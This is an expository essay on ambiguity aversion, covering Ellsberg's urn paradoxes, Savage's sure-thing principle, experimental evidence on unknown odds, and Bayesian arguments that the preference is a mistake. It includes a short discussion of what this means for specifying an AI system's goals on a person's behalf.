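# Ambiguity aversion and preferences about one's own knowledge: rational agents and the specification of AI values

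## Ellsberg's urns and the terms of the dispute

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for bets with known odds over comparable bets with unknown odds. Economists and philosophers have argued about it since the early 1960s, mostly using imaginary urns of coloured balls. It interests them because it conflicts with the standard theory of rational choice, in which an agent weights each act's possible outcomes by a single set of probabilities and picks the act with the best weighted average. They still disagree about whether the preference is irrational or the theory needs revising. The answer also matters to anyone deciding what another agent, such as an AI system, should pursue on people's behalf.

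### Two urns

The dispute took its present form in 1961, when the economist Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, asked readers to imagine two urns. Urn I holds 100 balls, some red and some black, but the chooser doesn't know how many of each. She has checked that Urn II holds exactly 50 red and 50 black balls. She will draw one ball and win $100 if it is the right colour.

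Asked which colour she would rather bet on, most people in her place are indifferent, whichever urn the ball comes from. Ellsberg then offered a choice of urn with the colour fixed: red from Urn I or red from Urn II, and after that, black from Urn I or black from Urn II. Most of those he asked took Urn II both times. A small minority took Urn I both times, and some didn't care. (He collected the answers informally, so they are weak evidence of how common the pattern is.)

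Either choice alone would be unremarkable. Someone who would rather bet on red from Urn II may simply suspect that Urn I is mostly black. But then she ought to jump at black from Urn I, and she doesn't. If her choices reflected probabilities, she would have to hold both

P(red from II) > P(red from I) and P(black from II) > P(black from I).

The two probabilities on the left add up to 1, and so do the two on the right, so adding the inequalities gives the contradiction 1 > 1. The definition of ambiguity aversion therefore has to cover bets both on and against an event, because either choice alone could come from a hunch about the contents of the urn.

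Many of the people Ellsberg asked still chose red from Urn II when he cut its share of red balls to 49 in 100, so the preference is more than a way of breaking ties. Seeing a sample of one red and one black ball from Urn I made them somewhat less reluctant to draw from it, but they would still pay much less for that draw than for one from Urn II.

### Three colours

Ellsberg's other example uses a single urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. The chooser compares a bet on red with a bet on black, then a bet on "red or yellow" with a bet on "black or yellow".

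| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60 balls) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) | Share of winning balls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 | between 0 and 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | between 1/3 and 1 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

The usual choices are red over black, and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow". In both the chooser takes the bet whose share of winning balls she knows. Now suppose that she has some probability for each colour and wants the best prospect of the $100. Her first choice means

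P(red) > P(black).

Her second means

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow),

and taking P(yellow) from both sides leaves P(black) > P(red). No assignment of probabilities satisfies both, however odd her opinions about the urn.

Risk aversion does not explain the choices either. In the standard theory, a risk-averse person prefers a certain $50 to an even chance of $100 or nothing because each further dollar is worth less to them. But every bet in the table pays either $100 or nothing, so only the probability of winning $100 should matter. Ellsberg noted that a rule of avoiding the worst payoff also fails to explain the choices, because the worst payoff is $0 in all four bets.

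### Savage's theory and the sure-thing principle

The disputed theory is that of the statistician Leonard Savage. *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954 and cited here in its second edition (Savage 1972), describes every decision in terms of states, events, acts and outcomes. A state is a full description of whatever the agent is uncertain about, so far as it bears on the decision. For the three-colour urn, the obvious states are "red", "black" and "yellow". An event is a set of states, such as "not red". An act assigns an outcome to each state, so each row of the table is an act and the dollar amounts are its outcomes. One of the three views of the urn depends on how broadly Savage defines an outcome, which he calls a "consequence". It is "anything that may happen to the person", including health, the approval of friends and the well-being of others as well as money.

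The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For an act f, with p(s) the probability of state s and u the utility function,

EU(f) = Σ p(s) · u(f(s)).

If $100 has utility 1 and $0 has utility 0, the bet on red has expected utility P(red), and the bet on "black or yellow" has expected utility P(black) + P(yellow). Savage derived such probabilities from preferences between acts, rather than assuming that people have them in mind. He laid down postulates for these preferences and proved that anyone who satisfies them all chooses as if she were maximising expected utility with a single set of probabilities. An observer could then infer her probabilities from her bets.

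Ellsberg's urns challenge the sure-thing principle, under which a choice between two acts should not depend on states in which both give the same outcome. Savage introduces it with a businessman considering buying a property just before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew that the Republican would win, and also if he knew that the Democrat would, so he should buy without waiting for the result. Savage thought that hardly any other principle of decision, outside logic itself, was so readily accepted.

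In the urn, the bets on red and on black both pay $0 if the ball is yellow. Raising that payment to $100 turns them into the bets on "red or yellow" and "black or yellow". The two bets in each pair still pay the same as each other if the ball is yellow, and the second pair pays exactly what the first did if the ball is red or black. So someone who prefers red to black should also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow", but people usually choose red from the first pair and "black or yellow" from the second.

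The temptation is easy to understand, though, because the same extra $100 on yellow affects the two bets differently. Added to the bet on black, it makes the chance of winning known, since the black and yellow balls together number exactly 60 out of 90. Added to the bet on red, it turns a known chance of one third into an unknown one between one third and certainty. Savage's principle doesn't allow this effect to matter, because it has the chooser compare the acts one state at a time. Much of the dispute is about whether a rational person may consider how states combine.

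The two-urn choices break the same principle, though less obviously. Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, treats each state as a pair of draws, one from each urn. Bets on red from Urn I and red from Urn II pay the same whenever the two balls match, so only the states in which the balls differ should affect the choice. In those states, red from Urn II wins exactly when black from Urn I does. The principle therefore requires a person who prefers red from Urn II to red from Urn I to prefer black from Urn I to black from Urn II.

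Savage accepted that people often violate his postulates. He wanted them mainly as a standard to "police my own decisions for consistency", much as one uses logic to find contradictions in one's beliefs. A survey of hasty answers would therefore be a poor objection to him, so Ellsberg looked for people who would keep to their choices after seeing the conflict. The economists Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson sided with the postulates. Jacob Marschak, another economist, violated them cheerfully, while the decision theorist Howard Raiffa was inclined to violate them but felt guilty about it. According to Ellsberg, Savage himself was among those who persisted, at least when Ellsberg last tested him. The responses of a few eminent colleagues cannot settle what is rational, but they make it hard to attribute the choices to inattention.

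### Chance, credence and ambiguity

"Probability" can mean either a chance or a credence. A chance is a feature of the world, such as the share of red balls in an urn. A credence is an agent's degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 for certainty that it is false to 1 for certainty that it is true. In *Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances*, Bradley (2015) leaves open what chances are, perhaps frequencies or the dispositions that produce them. His argument requires only that people can have beliefs about chances, just as they have beliefs about events. Savage's theory does not separate chances from credences. Pawitan and Lee (2021) observe in *On rereading Savage* that Savage's probability covers the toss of a fair coin and the re-election of a president in the same way.

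In the three-colour urn, the chooser knows that the chance of red is 1/3. The chance of black is somewhere between 0 and 2/3, and she doesn't know where. She may still have a definite credence in black. If she considers every number of black balls from 0 to 60 equally likely, the average is 30, so her credence in black is 1/3, the same as her credence in red. The colours still differ in what she believes about their chances. A defender of Savage can describe that difference, but, as Hill stresses, on Savage's theory it has no bearing on which bet she should take, and it seems to many people that it should.

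Risk is uncertainty about an outcome whose chances are known, as in a draw from Urn II. Ambiguity is uncertainty about the chances themselves because of missing information, as in a draw from Urn I. Many researchers call ambiguity "uncertainty" or "Knightian uncertainty", after the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished measurable risks from uncertainties that nobody can put a number on.

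Outside the laboratory, ambiguity comes in degrees and has more than one source. Ellsberg imagines an American who has never heard of cricket. If a coin decides whether England bats first, a bet on that involves only risk for him, but a large bet on England to win the match involves ambiguity. The chances can also be unclear when information is plentiful but conflicting. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, entered the details of one 70-year-old smoker into five online calculators of heart disease risk and got answers from 25% to 53%. Urns are simpler, which makes them good for exposing a contradiction but possibly misleading as a guide to real decisions. With balls of two colours, symmetry suggests an obvious credence of one half, but the smoker's case has no such symmetry.

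### Knowledge for use and knowledge for its own sake

"She prefers Urn II because she knows more about it" can be read in two ways, since there are two reasons to want knowledge. The usual reason is that knowledge improves later choices. If the chooser could count the balls in Urn I before naming a colour, she would name the more common one. If she initially gave equal credence to each of the 101 possible mixtures, counting would raise her chance of winning from one half to about three quarters. Any agent that maximises expected utility would value the count for that reason.

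But in Ellsberg's choice no one offers to count the balls, and knowing that Urn II is evenly mixed doesn't help anyone guess the next ball. If anything, Urn I is more useful, because over a long run of draws with replacement from the same urn, an agent could learn something only from Urn I. So if a wish for knowledge lies behind the usual choices, it seems to be a wish for knowledge for its own sake, in which the agent dislikes not knowing its prospects even though nothing it does depends on finding out. Describing such an agent requires belief-dependent utility, which depends on what the agent believes as well as on what happens. Wanting this knowledge also differs from caring about chances, since a person could value having a good chance of winning, even if she loses, without caring whether she ever knew what the chance was.

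### Three views, and why a designer has to choose

On the first view, the usual choices are a mistake. Someone with no reason to expect black more than yellow should give red and black equal credence and be indifferent between betting on one and betting on the other. On the second view, the choices are a proper response to thin evidence, which may not justify any single credence in black and so permits a cautious rule. One such rule is maxmin, which ranks bets by their lowest expected utility over all the probabilities the evidence leaves open. On the third view, the choices express a preference about chances or about one's own knowledge, so the dollar amounts in the table leave out something the chooser cares about.

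Those who see ambiguity aversion as a mistake keep Savage's theory and hold that the person's preferences should change. Those who see it as a response to thin evidence reject one of his postulates, usually the sure-thing principle. The third view can keep the principle and describe the outcomes differently. Bradley suggests that losing after having had no chance is worse than losing after having had a fair chance. If so, the bets on red and on black have different outcomes when the ball is yellow, and the principle does not apply to them.

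The label may not matter much to someone choosing only for herself, but it matters a good deal when one party acts on another's preferences. Hill's example is climate policy, where scientists supply the facts and society or its representatives supply the values. If the experts' probabilities include an attitude to uncertainty, this division of labour breaks down. A designer who specifies the goals of an AI system has the same problem, and can't solve it by watching what people choose. Ellsberg pointed out that choices reveal expectations and preferences together, and that an observer relies on Savage's postulates to separate them, but people who make the usual choices violate those postulates.

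Suppose a system places bets for a woman named Ann. She would rather bet on red from an urn with 49 red balls in 100 than on red from Urn I, though she can give no reason to expect fewer than 50 red balls in Urn I. If her preference is an error, the system should correct for it and draw from Urn I. If it is a response to her evidence, the system should consider what its own evidence supports. If it has counted the balls in Urn I and found exactly 50 red, the reason for caution is gone and it should again draw from Urn I. It should do the same if her concern is to have good chances, since 50 in 100 is better than 49. But if Ann values knowing her own odds, the count doesn't help her unless she knows the result. The system should then either tell her the number before it bets or draw from the urn with 49.

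## How people choose when the odds are unknown

Ellsberg's bets were hypothetical, but experimenters have since offered similar ones for real money and have mostly found the preference he described. It is far from universal, and it can shrink or reverse depending on the kind of bet, how much the chooser knows about the subject, and how the experimenter pays out. These variations are more useful than the average result for deciding whether the preference is a mistake, a form of caution or a taste.

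### How common and how strong the preference is

In an online study by Chapman and colleagues (2023), 71% of participants were ambiguity averse. Dennison (2023) cites that figure in *Making Decisions with Limited Information* and suggests that in-person experiments typically find more ambiguity aversion.

Ambiguity aversion can be common but weak. In *Measuring higher order ambiguity preferences*, 199 participants made the ambiguity-averse choice an average of 2.95 times out of five, compared with 2.5 expected from random choice. In five choices about risk, the same people took the risk-averse option 4.20 times on average, and 57% took it every time. The two attitudes may be largely unrelated. In several studies that Dennison reviews, people's risk aversion did not predict their ambiguity aversion.

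Another measure is the ambiguity premium, the amount by which a person values a bet with known odds above an ambiguous one. In *Testosterone and Cortisol Jointly Predict the Ambiguity Premium in an Ellsberg-Urns Experiment*, participants priced a bet on a bag with known contents and a bet on an ambiguous bag, and the average premium was positive. The researchers also used a separate task to estimate participants' beliefs about an ambiguous bag. Given those beliefs, the bet on the known bag had the higher expected utility on average. Some of the premium may therefore reflect pessimism about the ambiguous bag's contents, which Savage's theory allows, rather than ambiguity aversion.

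The method of payment can distort the results too. Experimenters often ask several questions and pay for only one of them, which they pick at random. With Ellsberg's urns this can hide the very attitude they want to measure. Suppose that a share r of the balls in Urn I is red, and that a coin decides whether the bet on red or the bet on black will count. Someone who draws from Urn I for both bets wins with probability

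½ · r + ½ · (1 − r) = ½,

whatever r is. The coin has removed the ambiguity, so an ambiguity-averse person no longer has a reason to avoid Urn I. To see this she has to treat the two questions as one problem, and Baillon, Halevy and Li (2022), in *Randomize at your own Risk*, found that about half of their ambiguity-averse subjects did so. Random payment roughly halved the measured aversion, according to Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*. Some published rates may be too low for that reason.

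Ellsberg's examples offer a gain at moderate odds. In their 2015 survey of the experiments, the economists Stefan Trautmann and Gijs van de Kuilen report that people often seek ambiguity when a gain is unlikely or when the outcome is a loss. One possible reason is that choices respond too weakly to differences in the likelihood of ambiguous events. Suppose an urn holds balls of ten colours in unknown proportions, and drawing a green one wins a prize. Someone with no reason to favour any colour would put the chance of winning at one in ten. But if she treats unlikely events and even chances too much alike, she will bet as if the chance were higher, and may prefer this urn to one with exactly ten green balls in 100. A general dislike of missing information would not explain this preference.

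Results can differ even within one experiment. *Ambiguity preferences for health* used gambles over changes in health instead of money. When a gamble could leave participants worse off, they tended to accept unknown odds only if the possible loss was milder than one they would accept with known odds. The data favoured this pattern over no difference by nearly three to one. When participants could only gain, unknown odds made no clear difference to how much they valued the gamble.

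### Competence, comparison and blame

People sometimes prefer uncertain odds to known ones when they know the subject well. *Ambiguity Aversion and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Fox, Goedde-Menke and Tannenbaum, 2021) describes an experiment, published by Chip Heath and Amos Tversky in 1991, with students who rated themselves knowledgeable about football and ignorant about politics, or the reverse. A football fan who gave his predicted winner a 70% chance, for example, would rather bet on the game than on drawing a winning poker chip from an urn in which 70 of the 100 chips won. But he would rather bet on chips than on his own forecast of which candidate would carry a state in the 1988 presidential election. Students who knew about politics did the opposite.

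Nobody knows the chance that a football team will win, so a dislike of unknown chances can't explain the fan's choices. Heath and Tversky proposed that people who bet want credit for winning as well as money. People enjoy winning through their own knowledge and are embarrassed to lose through ignorance, whereas a loss on the poker chips is only bad luck.

Other experiments that Fox and colleagues review support the claim about embarrassment. Curley and colleagues (1986) found more ambiguity aversion when other people were watching. Trautmann and colleagues (2008) found the same, but the aversion diminished or disappeared when the observers didn't know which outcome the chooser wanted and so couldn't tell a good choice from a bad one. Ambiguity aversion was also stronger in people who scored high on a scale of fear of negative evaluation.

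Ambiguity aversion also depends on comparison. In 1995 Craig Fox and Amos Tversky had some people judge a bet with known odds and an ambiguous bet side by side, while others judged only one of the two. The aversion was pronounced when people judged both bets, but it shrank or vanished between the groups that judged only one. Fox and Tversky called this effect comparative ignorance, meaning that an ambiguous bet is unattractive mainly when something reminds the chooser of what she could have known. The result is hard to square with the view that the aversion is a response to limited evidence, because the evidence about the ambiguous bet is just as limited when people judge it alone. That view could still be right, since people may need to see the bet with known odds to notice what information is missing.

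Somebody who knows more can also remind people of their ignorance. Chow and Sarin (2002) asked people to bet on which of two apples had more seeds. The bettors would pay more for the bet when the apples were whole than when someone else had cut them open and counted the seeds, though the bettors knew equally little in both cases.

### Lotteries in two stages

A bet on an ambiguous urn resembles a two-stage lottery, in which the urn's contents are determined first and a ball is drawn second. The chances at both stages can also be known. Suppose an experimenter draws at random one of eleven tickets numbered 0 to 10, puts that many red balls into an urn, adds black balls to make ten, and then draws a ball from the urn. The average ticket is 5, so the overall chance of red is one half, and one might expect anyone who works this out to value a bet on red like a bet on a coin toss. Economists call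 such a bet a compound lottery, and say that a person who values it by its overall chance "reduces" it.

In 2007 the economist Yoram Halevy asked people to price bets on four urns, one with known contents, one ambiguous and two compound. People who were indifferent to ambiguity strongly tended to price the compound lotteries like a simple even-chance bet. Halevy concluded that a failure to reduce compound lotteries underlay the Ellsberg paradox, though no single model fitted everyone.

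This finding matters to the dispute because the bettor in a compound lottery is told the odds at every stage. If the same people dislike both kinds of bet, ambiguity aversion starts to look like difficulty calculating probabilities. But once the experimenter has drawn a ticket, the bettor doesn't know the chance of red, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Someone who cares about that actual chance might dislike the compound lottery and the ambiguous urn for the same reason, without making an error about either.

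Later experiments haven't settled how close the link is. Fox and colleagues list two with results similar to Halevy's, by Abdellaoui and colleagues (2015) and by Dean and Ortoleva (2019), and an older one, by Bernasconi and Loomes (1992), with contrary results. In Chapman and colleagues' online study, 68% of participants were averse to compound risk and 71% were averse to ambiguity, but the similar percentages don't prove that these were the same people.

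Fox and colleagues devised a test that separates the number of stages from the kind of uncertainty. They distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing something that one could in principle know, from aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance. Their simplest version has three bets on red:

| Bet | Is anything about the urn unknown? | Is there a random draw? | Possible chances of winning |
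|---|---|---|---|
| A ball from an urn of one red and one black is red | No | Yes | 1/2 |
| A ball from an urn of three, each red or black, is red | Yes | Yes | 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 |
| Most of the balls in that urn of three are red | Yes | No | 0 or 1 |

Someone who thinks both colours equally likely and maximises expected utility is indifferent among the three bets. Someone who dislikes compound lotteries should prefer betting on the majority colour to betting on a draw from the same urn, because the majority bet has only one stage. Fox and colleagues predicted that people would prefer the draw. In their view, people dislike betting on their ignorance but mind it less with a random draw, because even someone who backs the minority colour may win.

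In six preregistered experiments, which used urns and real events such as football matches, ambiguity-averse people preferred bets with more chance and less ignorance, as the researchers had predicted. The less these people felt they knew, the more they wanted the element of chance. Some even chose stochastically dominated bets, meaning bets with worse prospects than the alternative.

These results are strong evidence against a dislike of stages as the general explanation, and they are also a problem for the maxmin rule. If every mixture of three balls is possible, the worst chance of winning is zero for both bets on the unknown urn, so a maxmin agent should be indifferent between them. The smooth model can produce the observed order of preference without referring to ignorance, because it penalises a bet for the spread of its possible chances, and that spread is widest for the bet on the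 majority. The most informative experiments may therefore be those in which Fox and colleagues changed only the description of a bet. Presenting the uncertainty as more a matter of knowledge or more a matter of chance changed the bet's appeal, even though the possible chances of winning stayed the same.

### Fifty choices per person

A pair of urn questions isn't enough to distinguish a settled attitude from a slip, so Dembo and colleagues went back to an experiment by Ahn and colleagues (2014), in which each of 154 subjects made 50 decisions. In each round, the subject divided a budget among three accounts, each of which paid out in a different state. Subjects knew that one state had a probability of 1/3, but not how the remaining 2/3 was split between the other two. This set-up resembles Ellsberg's three-colour urn. The prices of the accounts changed from round to round.

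A subject could avoid ambiguity altogether by putting equal numbers of tokens into the two ambiguous accounts, so that she received the same amount whichever of those two states came up. Her choices could also show Ellsberg's pattern. Suppose the known account has the middle price and she still buys more of it than of the cheaper ambiguous account. If she is using a single set of probabilities, she must give the cheaper account's state a probability below 1/3. If she does the same after the two ambiguous accounts swap prices, she must also give the other state a probability below 1/3. No single set of probabilities can explain both choices, because the probabilities of the two ambiguous states must add up to 2/3.

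Since almost nobody is perfectly consistent over 50 decisions, Dembo and colleagues scored how nearly each subject's choices fitted a given theory. A score of 0.9 means that the theory can accommodate all 50 choices once every budget shrinks by a tenth. Economists read the missing tenth as the most that the subject wasted through choices the theory can't explain. The share of subjects scoring above 0.9 depended a good deal on the theory:

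| Theory of the subject's choices | Subjects scoring above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, with the three states equally likely | 28.6% |
| A mixture of worst and best cases for the ambiguous states | 39.6% |
| Any stable preference that treats the three states as equally likely | 44.8% |
| Whichever of the previous two theories fits the subject better | 50.0% |
| Any stable preference that respects the known chances and treats the two ambiguous states alike | 68.2% |

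No subject fitted expected utility perfectly, and only 20 of the 154 made choices consistent with maximising anything. Much of the departure from Savage's theory was therefore inconsistency, but unknown odds don't seem to have caused it. When 168 other subjects did the same task with all three probabilities announced, their scores for consistency and for expected utility were statistically indistinguishable from those of the subjects facing ambiguity. If ambiguity aversion were mostly confusion about missing odds, choices in the ambiguous task should have been less consistent.

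Ambiguity added a pattern to the subjects' choices. Theories that let the probabilities of the ambiguous states vary from one decision to the next explained much more than theories with fixed probabilities. Because a more flexible theory can fit better even when choices contain only random errors, the researchers simulated subjects who treated the states as equally likely but made such errors. The flexible theories improved the fit less for these simulated subjects than for the real ones. For 80 of the 154 real subjects, the flexible theories accounted for more of the departure from expected utility than inconsistency did.

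Subjects differed widely from one another, which the averages don't show. One subject put nearly equal numbers of tokens into the two ambiguous accounts in almost every round. Expected utility scored 0.660 for this person, and the mixture of worst and best cases scored 0.852. The mixture better described 42.9% of subjects, while 44.8% looked more like people with fixed, equal probabilities. The typical subject put only slightly more weight on the worst case than on the best. When Ahn and colleagues first analysed these data, they also could not reject expected utility for a majority of subjects.

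The 68.2% in the table may include people who seek ambiguity as well as people who are averse to it, since that theory allows for both. Dembo and colleagues did not test the smooth model separately, because too many of its parts are unobservable. The problem with random payment mostly doesn't affect their data, because a subject facing 50 unpredictable budgets one after another could hardly use the lottery over rounds as a hedge.

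### Attitudes or beliefs learned from experience

The portfolio choices show a pattern but not its cause. *Ambiguity Preferences Are Distinct from Beliefs About Risk*, a preprint, attributes much of it to beliefs. In two experiments, with 53 and 298 participants, people learned by sampling what sort of outcomes went with each of several colours, then chose between more and less ambiguous options for real stakes. The researchers compared the maxmin rule with subjective recursive expected utility, a form of the smooth model in which a person has beliefs about the possible chances and a separate attitude to their spread. The recursive model fitted better in both experiments. Participants whose inferred beliefs were more dispersed were more likely to avoid ambiguity, and beliefs also explained apparent differences between age groups better than preferences did. The researchers conclude in the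 abstract that avoiding ambiguity is often "a cognitive rather than affective phenomenon".

Dennison's dissertation describes a task of the same name with samples of the same two sizes, so it very probably reports the same experiments. Participants first chose repeatedly between a safe $3 and a lottery with a stated chance of $7. Each lottery had a colour, and the chance was usually near 50% for one colour, near 0 or 100% for a second, and around 70% for a third. Participants then chose between a lottery in one of these colours, with its chance partly or wholly covered, and a lottery whose chance they could see. The first two colours had the same average chance and, when covered, displayed the same range. Someone who looks only at the worst chance in the displayed range should therefore treat them alike, while someone who dislikes spread should avoid the second.

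The 53 participants in the pilot, who were about 21 years old on average, avoided the wide colour. The larger sample, which Dennison recruited online to match the American population, was generally ambiguity seeking and preferred it. In the main regression table for that sample, the odds of choosing the visible lottery were about a quarter lower when the alternative was the wide colour rather than the narrow one. However, the text beside the table gives a different odds ratio, with an interval that includes no effect. The dissertation also reports identical estimates for the two samples of how far remembered spread explains the effect of colour on choice, which is hard to believe given that their preferences were opposite.

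This doesn't strictly contradict the preprint. The preprint's abstract compares people with more dispersed beliefs to people with less dispersed ones, while Dennison's main test compares how the same people treated two colours. Those with the most dispersed beliefs could be the most cautious even though most people like the wide colour. Still, the two accounts differ enough in emphasis that the direction of the effect is uncertain.

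It seems safer to conclude only that what people had learned about a colour affected their choices when the odds were hidden. In another part of the larger experiment, participants could watch a hidden lottery play out before choosing, and the result changed their choices more for the wide colour than for the narrow one. This is sensible, because one observation should matter more when beliefs are less settled.

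The influence of beliefs refutes a common way of applying the maxmin rule in psychology, which treats the displayed range as the whole set of probabilities that the person considers. Dennison concludes that it also falsifies the rule itself, but this is too strong, because the rule lets that set depend on the person. Someone who remembers that the green lottery was always near 50% may consider only chances from 40% to 60%, however much of the lottery the experimenter covers.

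The preprint's contrast between thought and feeling also needs care. In the recursive model, dispersed beliefs lead people to avoid ambiguity only if they dislike spread, and have no effect on someone who is neutral about it. Beliefs can help explain why one person avoids a bet more than another does, but only in combination with a dislike of spread.

### Distrust, confusion, caution or taste

*Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference* notes that some financial economists use ambiguity aversion to explain part of the equity premium, the extra return investors require for holding shares. That explanation would be much weaker if people in experiments avoided ambiguous urns only because they distrusted the experimenter.

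Participants can reasonably be suspicious of the ambiguous urn, because in many experiments the experimenter fills it without telling them how. Letting them choose their own colour should remove most of the worry, since anyone who suspects a surplus of black can bet on black. A participant who still avoided the urn out of distrust would have to believe that the experimenter could stack it against whichever colour she picked. Distrust is harder to rule out in bets such as the one on apple seeds, where someone else already knows the answer. People may offer less because they dislike being the one who doesn't know, or because someone who knows the count could be offering them a bad bet.

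Confusion probably explains some ambiguity aversion. Halevy's link between ambiguity aversion and how people treat compound lotteries suggests this, and Jia and colleagues reported in 2020 that learning about the Ellsberg paradox reduced ambiguity aversion but did not eliminate it. But Dembo and colleagues' subjects were no less consistent under ambiguity than under risk.

Caution about thin evidence fits the basic urn choices well, and it can explain why experts are less averse in their own field. It has more trouble explaining why a football fan prefers betting on his own forecast to betting on a draw of poker chips with the same odds. Good evidence would justify treating the two bets as equal, not preferring the ambiguous one. Perhaps he privately thinks his team's chances are better than the 70% he stated. Caution also has trouble explaining why people are more averse when they are being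 watched, since that doesn't change the evidence about an urn.

Those results suggest a preference, but not necessarily a preference for known chances. Much of the evidence concerns credit and blame, while Golman, Gurney and Loewenstein (2020), in *Information gaps for risk and ambiguity*, trace ambiguity aversion to how unpleasant an open question is to think about. Embarrassment cannot fully explain the aversion if Hayden and colleagues (2010) are right that rhesus macaques have it too.

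Even a complete record of someone's bets may not separate her beliefs about the odds from her attitude to not knowing them. Dembo and colleagues describe a subject who values a portfolio by putting a weight of 1/2 on the worse of the two ambiguous payoffs, 1/3 on the known one and 1/6 on the better ambiguous payoff. She may think that the two ambiguous states could share their 2/3 probability in any way, and give three quarters of her attention to the worst case and one quarter to the best. Or she may be sure that each of the two states has a probability between 1/6 and 1/2, and consider only the worst case. She would buy the same portfolios under either description, although her beliefs and attitude differ greatly between them.

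## The view that ambiguity aversion is a mistake

Bets alone may not show how much of someone's caution comes from her beliefs and how much from her attitude to not knowing. Bayesians answer that a rational agent represents all its uncertainty with a single set of credences and maximises expected utility, so it has no separate attitude to ambiguity. On their view, people who avoid the unknown urn without expecting it to be worse should learn to stop.

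### One credence for every event

The argument starts from the need to act. Someone facing Ellsberg's two urns may feel that she has no opinion about Urn I, but she still has to take one of the bets or walk away. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, made this argument in a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. In the last of them, *Knightian uncertainty* (2014), he wrote that for a Bayesian every decision is a bet on which action will turn out best, though people think of a bet as something a stranger offers and a sensible person turns down. Refusing an offer, stalling and looking for more information are also actions, each with its own possible outcomes. So however vague her opinion is, the argument goes, she has to turn it into a number before she can weigh her options.

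For Urn I the number is easy to find. Let P(k) be her credence that the urn holds k red balls out of 100. Her credence that she will draw red is

P(red) = Σ P(k) · k/100.

If she knows nothing that favours either colour, she gives 30 red balls the same credence as 70, 10 the same as 90, and so on. Each of these pairs averages 50, so P(red) is one half. This holds whether she expects a nearly even mixture or suspects that all the balls are the same colour. So a bet on Urn I is worth as much to her as a bet on Urn II, and more than a bet on an urn with 49 winning balls.

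Soares agrees with defenders of ambiguity aversion that human credences are imprecise, that people should expect surprises and widen their margins of error, and that it is often wise to delay a decision or refuse a bet. He thinks a Bayesian can do all of this. But he rejects a rule of choice that treats one kind of uncertainty differently from the rest.

But having to act doesn't by itself commit someone to a single credence, because the maxmin rule also produces a choice without settling on one number. To derive a single set of credences from choices, a Bayesian needs Savage's postulates, and one of them, the sure-thing principle, is what is in dispute. Gilboa (2014), in *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm*, argues that rationality does not imply Bayesianism, contrary to a common view among economists. To show that Ellsberg's subjects are making a mistake, a Bayesian needs an argument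 that starts from something those subjects accept.

### Raiffa's coin

Howard Raiffa, who was drawn to the usual choices himself, offered such an argument in a 1961 comment on Ellsberg's article. If the chooser may name her own colour for Urn I, she can toss a fair coin and bet on red if it lands heads and on black if it lands tails. Her chance of winning is then one half whatever the urn contains, for the same reason that random payment can hide ambiguity aversion in an experiment. Since the coin gives her the same chance with Urn I as with Urn II and costs nothing, she has no reason to pay extra for Urn II, let alone to choose it when only 49 of its 100 balls win.

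The coin doesn't help someone who has to bet on a fixed colour, as in Ellsberg's questions. But Raiffa also had an argument about the three-colour urn, where people usually prefer betting on red to betting on black, and on "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". He combined the two bets people prefer into one gamble and the two they reject into another, with a coin toss deciding which bet counts.

| Ball drawn | Preferred bets: red on heads, "black or yellow" on tails | Rejected bets: black on heads, "red or yellow" on tails |
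|---|---|---|
| Red | Wins on heads | Wins on tails |
| Black | Wins on tails | Wins on heads |
| Yellow | Wins on tails | Wins on tails |

The left-hand gamble gives someone with the usual preferences the bet she likes better, however the coin lands, so it seems she ought to prefer that gamble. But both gambles give an even chance of $100 whatever the colour of the ball, so she has no reason to prefer either one.

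Defenders of ambiguity aversion reply that the value of the coin depends on when she tosses it. If the contents of Urn I are already fixed, the coin gives her an even chance whatever they are. But if someone fills the urn after the toss, he may know which colour she has to bet on, so the coin no longer guarantees her an even chance.

The order can matter even if nobody is working against her, because it affects how she values the gamble. Suppose she is sure that Urn I holds at least 40 balls of each colour and looks only at the worst case. She then values a bet on either colour at 40 chances in 100. If she imagines the coin landing first, she expects to end up with one of these bets, so she values the gamble at 40 in 100 too. If she imagines the contents as fixed before the coin lands, she values it at 50 in 100. Someone who thinks in the first way sees no use for the coin. Someone who thinks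 in the second way is happy to toss it, but she can also be indifferent between the two gambles in the table while preferring each bet on the left to its counterpart on the right.

A Bayesian will answer that the coin carries no information about the urn, so it shouldn't matter whether the bettor thinks first about the coin or the urn. That seems right about her chance of winning. It also creates a difficulty for anyone who gladly tosses the coin, sees heads and then wants to swap her bet on red for one on Urn II, since she has learned nothing about Urn I. But the answer assumes that the value of a gamble shouldn't depend on how she groups its stages, and an ambiguity-averse person may deny this. Baillon, Halevy and Li found that about half of their ambiguity-averse subjects used a random device to hedge, which suggests that many people see Raiffa's point and many do not.

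### When someone else may have set the odds

In a 2009 article in *Economics and Philosophy* that attacked the literature on ambiguity aversion, the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein explained why so many people might make the usual choices by mistake. They argued that outside the laboratory, the person who offers a bet can often influence the odds or knows more about them. People learn to be wary of such bets and carry the habit into experiments where nobody has rigged the odds.

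A short calculation shows how little suspicion it takes. A stranger has filled Urn I with 100 balls and offers a woman a bet on red. She has a credence q that he planned this offer and put in only 30 red balls. If he didn't, she has no reason to favour either colour. Her credence in winning is

q · 0.3 + (1 − q) · 0.5 = 0.5 − 0.2q.

At q = 0.05 this comes to 0.49, so she is indifferent between his bet and one on an urn with 49 red balls in 100. At q = 0.1 it comes to 0.48, and she prefers the known urn. If he had offered her a bet on black, she would have been equally suspicious of the black balls and made the same choice. She maximises expected utility throughout. Her credences of 0.48 for red and 0.48 for black need not add up to 1, because each depends on which bet he chose to offer.

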